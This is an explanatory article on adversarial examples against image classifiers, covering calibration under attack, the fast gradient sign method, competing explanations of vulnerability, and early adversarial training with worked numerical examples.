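# Adversarial training with fast perturbations, and the confidence of fooled networks

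## What adversarial examples and classifier confidence are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker shifts a photograph's pixel values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the phenomenon its name, but the idea is older. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004. It also credits a second group, Biggio and colleagues, with independently finding an effective gradient-based attack in 2013.

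The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. This makes the network more accurate on attacked images but somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. The network still gets many attacked images wrong, and it may assign a high probability to the wrong label, which is a problem for anyone who uses that probability to decide whether to trust the answer.

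### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of an image classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ is its probability. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through an image with three possible labels. The logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.09, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier predicts chicken. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

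During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how bad a prediction is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, $L = -\log p_y$. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. It grows without limit as the probability of the true label approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

The loss also keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in an answer that is already correct. Doubling all three logits changes the probabilities to 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02. The prediction is still chicken, but the loss on a chicken picture drops from 0.37 to 0.11. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, raising its confidence can reduce the loss further. But higher confidence increases the loss on images the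 network gets wrong. With the doubled logits, the loss on a dog picture is 3.91.

Training adjusts the network's weights using the gradient of this loss, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The same method can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. An attacker can use that gradient to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss, and most attacks in this field are based on it.

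### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, 0.69 in the chicken example. Calibration is agreement between that number and how often the classifier is right. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration would require this at every confidence level $p$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

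No finite test set can check that condition exactly, since confidence varies continuously. Guo and colleagues therefore sort predictions into $M$ bins of equal width and compare accuracy with confidence inside each bin. The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, acc is the fraction of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. If a classifier makes ten predictions, all at 90% confidence, and six are correct, they all fall into one bin with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.9, so the ECE is 0.3.

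Now suppose an attack makes all ten wrong and leaves the confidence at 90%. Accuracy is zero, so the gap is 0.9. The same thing happens however the predictions spread over the bins. With acc equal to zero everywhere, the formula shrinks to

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m)$$

which is simply the average confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supply a nearly pure case. Their attack drove a simple softmax classifier of handwritten digits to a 99.9% error rate, at an average confidence of 79.3%. Its ECE under that attack must have been about 0.79.

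This makes ECE an awkward measure under attack. A ten-class classifier that spread its probability almost evenly and got every image wrong would have an ECE of about 0.1, which is much better than the 0.3 of a classifier that is right six times in ten. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, and many networks under attack are well below that. The paper also reports the average confidence on wrong predictions alone, which measures confident errors more directly.

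### What the attacker may do

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model, a statement of which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Most work on images limits the changes with the maximum norm. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, the list of changes to every pixel value, the rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. The attacker may change every value at once, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 of them, three per pixel. Some researchers instead use the Euclidean norm, which limits the combined size of the changes and allows large changes to a few pixels.

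Three collections of images recur in this literature, each with its own customary budget.

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, and a common budget is 0.3 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and the usual budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of digital colour.
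- ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs, usually sorted into a thousand classes, with a usual budget of 4/255.

The MNIST figure is much larger than the others. Goodfellow and colleagues justify large budgets for MNIST by arguing that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

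In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different network and then tries them on the target. Transferred attacks often work, but usually less well than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist adversarial examples, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under a white-box attack of seven gradient steps, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. When they computed the same kind of attack on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy trained only on natural images it was 86.0%, so testing that attack alone would have made the network seem almost invulnerable.

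The 87.3% is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of hardened networks, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might fool the network on more images, so this share is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overestimates it.

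RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, to try to keep the bound tight. Each later attack targets only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and the last uses no gradients. Among the 186 hardened models surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 network by this test has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier in the same comparison. Its robust accuracy is 75.28%, so it still misclassifies roughly one image in four when attacked within the budget.

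*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes this budget, arguing that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly. That is a good reason not to use robust accuracy to predict how a deployed system with a detector would perform. The objection matters less when comparing training methods, which mainly requires testing every method at the same budget and using perturbations that don't change the true label. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient.

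### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula, which later work has largely kept:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the min-max objective of adversarial training, the inner maximum is the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause for an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a network with weights $\theta$. The attacker tries to find this maximum. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average over the data.

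In practice the two jobs alternate. The training program takes a batch of images, looks for a damaging perturbation of each one against the current weights, and makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Because the weights have changed, it looks for new perturbations for the next batch. The update treats each perturbation as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still went down consistently.

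If the maximum loss over all perturbations within the budget is small for an image, then none of those perturbations can fool the network on it. But nobody computes the true maximum during training, and a poor search can also produce a low adversarial loss by missing the damaging perturbations. A better search takes more gradient steps per image, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image on CIFAR-10.

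### The 2013 discovery and its slow search

Szegedy and colleagues set up the attack the other way round. Instead of fixing a budget and maximizing the loss, they chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$ instead. The constant $c$ controls how much keeping the change small matters relative to making the wrong label likely. They tried different values of $c$ in a line search, and for each one ran L-BFGS, an optimization method that uses a series of gradients to estimate how the loss surface curves.

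For every network and image tested, the search found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. Such changes could make AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, classify many kinds of objects as ostriches. On MNIST, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced small networks' accuracy from nearly perfect to zero. Random noise was far less damaging. Even when noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, the classifier still got 51% of them right.

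To test whether adversarial examples arise because a network memorizes quirks of its own training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained one network on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the perturbations to an average of 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The weakness therefore wasn't specific to one network or one sample of data. They guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, but said they did not deeply understand how often these occur.

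They also tried to fix the problem by training a small MNIST network on a mix of ordinary data and adversarial examples, continually replacing some of the adversarial examples with new ones. Test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with weight decay alone (a standard penalty on large weights). This improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers. They gave no figure for how well the retrained network resisted a new attack.

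Adversarial training with L-BFGS is hard to scale because every image needs its own search, with several values of $c$ and many gradients for each. If, for example, a search takes five values of $c$ and twenty gradients per value, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images needs five million gradient computations to build the adversarial examples, while ordinary training needs 50,000 in all. The examples also become outdated as the weights change. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, describes adversarial training with L-BFGS as almost impossible on big datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues had called it impractical for the same reason in 2014, when they proposed replacing L-BFGS with the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient per image.

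## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation (2014)

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation needed to search for adversarial examples by fixing the maximum perturbation size ε in advance and approximating what Mądry and colleagues later wrote as the inner maximum of the min-max objective. Very close to a given image, the loss is roughly linear, which makes it easy to maximize within that limit.

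### Deriving the method

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its entry $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as value $i$ increases. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only needs to make the sum as large as possible. The maximum norm limits each $\delta_i$ separately to the range from −ε to ε, which means that the best choice for one pixel value has nothing to do with the choice for any other. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If $g_i$ is negative, it is −ε. Putting these together gives

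$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the linear approximation holds, it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values $|g_i|$.

For a toy image with three pixels, a gradient of (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) and a budget of 0.1, FGSM adds 0.1 to the first pixel, subtracts 0.1 from the second and adds 0.1 to the third. The loss rises by about 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.092. The third pixel hardly affects the loss, but it moves as far as the first because the maximum norm limits only the largest change to any pixel. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that under a Euclidean limit the best perturbation points along the gradient itself, so it changes the influential pixels most.

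FGSM requires one forward pass, which computes the logits and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The L-BFGS search in the earlier example needed a hundred times as many gradient computations per image.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the budget exactly, because the classifier's score is linear in the pixels and the loss always rises as the score of the true class falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, how close FGSM comes to the most damaging perturbation depends on how accurate the linear approximation is over the whole distance ε.

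### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that deep networks are vulnerable because they are so far from linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$, the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights, usually plus a constant. Adding a perturbation changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The attacker lowers it most by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, and then

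$$w \cdot \delta = -\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = -\varepsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the score changes by an amount proportional to $n$, so many tiny changes, each perhaps smaller than the camera's rounding error, add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when the rest of the image is much stronger.

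Suppose a two-class classifier works on 28 by 28 images, so that $n$ = 784, and its weights have an average size of 0.05. With ε = 0.25, the attack shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the original image had a score of 4 in favour of the correct class, the classifier was 98.2% confident. After the attack the score is −5.8, and the classifier is 99.7% confident in the wrong class. Smaller budgets give the results in between:

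| ε | Score | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | correct | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.04 | correct | 88.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | correct | 52.0% |
| 0.15 | −1.88 | wrong | 86.8% |
| 0.20 | −3.84 | wrong | 97.9% |
| 0.25 | −5.80 | wrong | 99.7% |

Confidence falls to about 50% as the image reaches the boundary between the classes and then rises again on the other side. An attacker who stopped just past the boundary would leave the classifier wrong but unsure. FGSM always uses the whole budget ε, so on a nearly linear classifier it usually goes well past the boundary. Some of the high confidence that Goodfellow and colleagues measured therefore comes from how the attack works and their choice of ε. Later work found that the networks and their training also contribute.

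Now suppose each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random. Each move raises or lowers the score by 0.0125, and most of these changes cancel, so the typical total change is 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. A score of 4 would stay close to 4, and the noise would have to land more than eleven standard deviations from its average to change the answer. In this example the attack is 28 times as effective as noise of the same size, and in general the factor is √n. This fits the noise experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

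Deep networks have many linear parts, although they are not linear as a whole. The common ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers choose such units because they make networks easier to train. Those who use S-shaped units, they added, tune them to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle of the curve. They concluded that this linear behavior makes networks both easier to train and vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

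### What FGSM did to undefended networks

If networks really are close to linear, a single step computed from one gradient should fool them often. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several classifiers that had no defence:

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
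| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed images, whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with today's usual budget of 8/255 on ordinary pixel values.

The maxout network on MNIST resisted the attack slightly more often than the simple softmax classifier, but it was much more confident when it failed. A user who rejected every answer with a confidence below 90% would probably still have accepted most of its mistakes. The RBF network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Its confidence can fall below 10% with ten classes because it estimates the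 probability of each class separately. However, it was much less accurate in general, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

The best-known example from the paper is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, Google's ImageNet classifier at the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although people see no difference. When the perturbation pattern was the only input, the top label was "nematode" at 8.2%, so the pattern produces the "gibbon" label only in combination with the photograph. This is a single example that the researchers selected, so it doesn't show how often the attack made GoogLeNet more confident.

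To test the linear explanation more directly, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the maxout network's ten logits for one image of a 4 as they increased ε. The logits followed straight segments, and the network gave the same wrong answer over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the guess by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. If any large enough perturbation roughly along the gradient works, adversarial examples fill broad regions. That would also explain why they often transfer between networks, provided that different networks learn similar weights.

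To test this last idea, the team gave FGSM examples made for the maxout network to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference suggests that the maxout network behaves much like a linear classifier. But two quite different classifiers could both mistake a 4 for a 9 because the digits look alike. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of the shared mistakes.

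"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested the MNIST classifiers on 10,000 images of random noise. The maxout network assigned a single digit more than 50% probability on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The RBF network never did. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, and softmax turns a large score into high confidence whether or not the input resembles a digit.

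The success of FGSM is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it may seem. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can work even if the loss curves a good deal between the original image and the altered one, as long as most of the signs remain correct. Its success shows that the straight-line approximation is good enough to fool networks, but not that linearity causes their vulnerability.

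### The boundary-tilting objection

The best-developed early criticism came from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that the attack shifts the score by εmn. Their complaint is that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels. For a linear classifier with a score of $s$, the smallest budget that changes the answer is

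$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|s|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

In the example above, ε* is 4/39.2, or about 0.10. Enlarging the image to fifty times as many pixels, with weights of the same size and pattern, makes both the shift and the score fifty times as large, so ε* stays at about 0.10.

Tanay and Griffin checked this with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers trained to leave a wide gap between two classes. They trained one to separate 3s from 7s at the original 28 by 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both sets. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 and 31, respectively. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so fifty times as many dimensions did not make the images noticeably easier to attack.

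They also built a problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM separates the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to move every pixel in the right half by 0.5, which turns that half grey and makes the image ambiguous to a person too. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension cannot be enough to cause adversarial examples.

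Their alternative explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Real images hardly vary along some directions in that space. A classifier's boundary can tilt along such a direction without changing how real images are classified, but the tilted boundary may pass very close to those images.

To see how this works in two dimensions, suppose two classes have centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second coordinate barely varies in the data. A vertical boundary through the origin separates the classes and lies at a distance of 1 from each centre. If the boundary tilts by an angle $\theta$, the distance becomes $\cos\theta$. At 81 degrees it is 0.16, so a perturbation about a sixth as long can cross the boundary, yet the classifier still classifies almost all unperturbed data correctly. Tanay and Griffin calculate a similar case in which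 the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classifier's answer on only 0.2% of the data.

To measure tilt in general, they use a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages and at right angles to the line joining them. They call the angle between this boundary and that of any other linear classifier the deviation angle. Then they reflect one class's average image $i$ in the classifier's boundary, as in a mirror, and call the reflection $m(i)$. If $j$ is the average of the other class, the strength of the adversarial examples is

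$$s = \arctan\frac{\|j - m(i)\|}{\|i - m(i)\|}$$

The strength is zero if the reflection lands on the other average, since crossing the boundary then turns an image into a typical member of the other class. It approaches 90 degrees if the reflection hardly moves. When the boundary passes about midway between the two averages, the strength equals the deviation angle.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the boundary's tilt to overfitting. They returned to the problem with black and white halves and replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, whose labels nobody can predict. An SVM that could tolerate some training errors had a deviation angle of 3% of a right angle. One that had to classify every training image correctly did so by using directions with little variance, and its deviation was 97%. It had adversarial examples with faint, noisy perturbations, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, even though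 it was a linear classifier. On real 3s and 7s, the deviation rose from 5% to 92% of a right angle as they weakened the penalty on large weights.

One of Tanay and Griffin's own results shows that overfitting is an incomplete explanation. When they rescaled each pixel to have the same variance before training and chose the penalty that gave the best test performance, the test error was only 1.2%, but the deviation angle was 95% of a right angle, more than for any SVM trained on the raw pixels. So a classifier can do well on new images and still have a badly tilted boundary. They conjectured that deep networks have a curved version of the same problem, but they tested only linear classifiers and said they did not know how to regularize deep networks to prevent it.

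### What survives of each view

The claim that the effect grows with dimension holds only in a weaker form. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that $m$ does not stay constant as $n$ grows. Engineers normally start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the outputs at a similar scale whatever the number of inputs. The shift then grows in proportion to √n rather than $n$. In the worked example, keeping $m$ at 0.05 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would produce a shift of about 53 at ε = 0.007. If $m$ shrinks with √n, the shift is 3.8, which would still nearly cancel a score of 4 with an ε 36 times smaller than on MNIST.

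This also answers part of the objection about ratios. In a network that starts this way, the shift increases with $n$ while the score stays about the same size, so ε* falls. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts through training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on ordinary images did not depend on the size, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values grew in proportion to √n and the networks became easier to fool. Training on multi-step adversarial examples reduced this growth and, at high enough strength, removed it.

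The images themselves don't explain the result of that experiment, since copying pixels adds no information. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that, for MNIST digits enlarged in this way, the best possible classifier is equally robust at any resolution if the budget is adjusted for the longer Euclidean distances in larger images. Ordinary training doesn't find that classifier, but Tanay and Griffin's SVMs, which had a penalty on large weights, may have come closer to it.

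Recent experiments with real photographs are consistent with this. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on the same pictures shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels across. Attacks generally became easier as resolution increased. For one adversarially trained network on pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell from 0.000667 at the lowest resolution to 0.0000219 at the highest, which means the typical change per pixel value fell from about 0.026 to 0.005. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry and the data or the architecture of the networks.

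Near-linear behaviour also has some mathematical support. Bubeck and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one gradient step fools most two-layer networks with random weights, because these networks behave almost linearly over large regions. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extend the result to deeper networks. These results help explain why an attack that needs little computation can find adversarial examples. General arguments that such examples must exist do not explain this. Training changes the weights, so these proofs are only suggestive for trained networks.

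Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where a trained network switches from one linear piece to another along a line between two images. They found that an image and its FGSM example usually lie on different pieces, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. They regard this as a refutation of the linear explanation. It refutes the strict version, but a path with many small bends can still be straight enough for the gradient at its start to be useful. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) raise a more damaging objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. If linearity were the main cause of adversarial examples, less linear classifiers should be more robust, but they have not turned out to be.

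Tilting has gained more support as a description of where the boundary lies than as an account of overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows how ordinary training can leave a network sensitive to directions in which the data never varies. When the training images lie in a linear subspace of the input space, each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a multiple of a training image, so it can only move them within that subspace. The weights keep their random starting values in directions perpendicular to the subspace, and an attacker can exploit those values.

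In this setting, Melamed and colleagues prove that the network's output has a large gradient pointing away from the data. If half the units are active and nine tenths of the directions lie outside the subspace, the length of this gradient is almost certainly at least 0.47, regardless of the number of training images. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce it. The tilt here comes from weights that training never changed, so it can occur without overfitting. Their proof that a small perturbation changes the network's answer requires many more directions outside the subspace than hidden units. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, this allows fewer than ten hidden units. Real images also fit the assumption of a flat subspace only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance.

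Neither account covers every case. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial examples also exist among images that stay within the natural range of the data, which a tilt along unused directions cannot explain. More recently, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that networks become vulnerable by storing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. They add that researchers still do not agree on the basic mechanism.

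## The first training runs on cheap adversarial examples (2014 and 2015)

Networks can be trained on adversarial examples without an explanation of why they are vulnerable, but the training needs a fast way to make many examples. FGSM provided one. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured the attacks' running times on a laptop. Against a small fully connected MNIST network, FGSM took 10 milliseconds per image and the older L-BFGS search took more than 2 seconds. At those speeds, making one altered copy of each of the 60,000 training images would take ten minutes with FGSM and at least 33 hours with L-BFGS, and every pass through the data needs new copies.

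### The objective and one update

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y) = \alpha L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\bigl(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\bigr)$$

They set α to 0.5 in every experiment, which gives the two losses equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try other values.

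A toy logistic regression classifier with two input pixels can illustrate one training update. Its weights are 3 and −1, and it has no constant term. The training image has pixel values of 0.8 and 0.4 and belongs to the positive class, and ε is 0.25.

1. The forward pass gives a score of 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.4 = 2. The classifier is 88% confident in the correct class, and the clean loss is 0.127.
2. The backward pass gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, (−0.095, −0.048), and with respect to the pixels, (−0.358, 0.119).
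3. FGSM uses only the signs of the pixel gradient. It lowers the first pixel by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, so the altered image is (0.55, 0.65).
4. A second forward pass gives this image a score of 1 and a loss of 0.313. A second backward pass gives a weight gradient of (−0.148, −0.175).
5. The program averages the two weight gradients and moves the weights in the opposite direction. With a learning rate of 1, they become 3.12 and −0.89.

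The altered image has more influence on the update than the clean one because the classifier gives its correct label a lower probability. After the update, a new FGSM attack on the same image produces a loss of 0.278, down from 0.313. The program then discards the altered image and makes a new one the next time the clean image comes up. Szegedy and colleagues had used a pool of adversarial examples that was only partly renewed, so some examples had been made to fool earlier versions of the network's weights.

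FGSM leaves little choice but to treat the perturbation as fixed during the update. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its derivative doesn't show how the attack would change with new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks that do have a useful derivative, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, but found much less benefit. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) used a related method that looks for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities, so it needs no labels. They similarly got better results by ignoring the perturbation's derivative, because it was so volatile.

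Each update needs two forward and two backward passes, about twice the computation of ordinary training. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, dropped the clean loss and trained only on FGSM examples, which made each epoch take roughly 70% longer than in ordinary training.

### What the objective does to a linear classifier

Logistic regression shows exactly what the network is learning to minimize, because FGSM finds the worst perturbation there. Let $y$ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The ordinary loss is $\log(1+\exp(-y(w^\top x+b)))$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels points along $-yw$. The FGSM perturbation is therefore $-\varepsilon y\,\text{sign}(w)$. Whatever the label, it lowers the score of the true class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\|w\|_1$. The adversarial loss is

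$$\log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

In the toy example $\|w\|_1$ is 4, so the attack lowers the score by 1, as in step 4. The formula printed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is correct only for the positive class, because it leaves the label out of the gradient. For the negative class, it would lower the loss instead of raising it. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor's *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) pointed out this omission.

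The new term looks like L1 weight decay, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the training loss. But weight decay sits outside the logarithm, and the adversarial penalty sits inside it, where a large enough score can cancel it. How hard the penalty pushes on the weights depends on the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class after the attack. For the 784-pixel classifier from the linear explanation, with $\|w\|_1$ = 39.2 and ε = 0.25, the penalty is 9.8:

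| Score of the true class | Score after the attack | Adversarial loss | Strength of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −5.8 | 5.80 | 0.997 |
| 9.8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.100 |
| 15 | 5.2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

At a score of 15, the adversarial penalty has almost no effect on training. Weight decay would have the same strength λ in every row, even for a classifier that already resists the attack easily. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most important difference between adversarial training and weight decay. They added that the adversarial penalty may never fade, and that adversarial training worsens the fit of a classifier that already fits its data poorly.

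Galloway and colleagues doubt that the penalty fades in practice. When they trained a logistic regression classifier on 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, the attacked images were misclassified for most of training, so the penalty stayed at full strength. The weights shrank, which made the classifier less confident, and the training loss went up.

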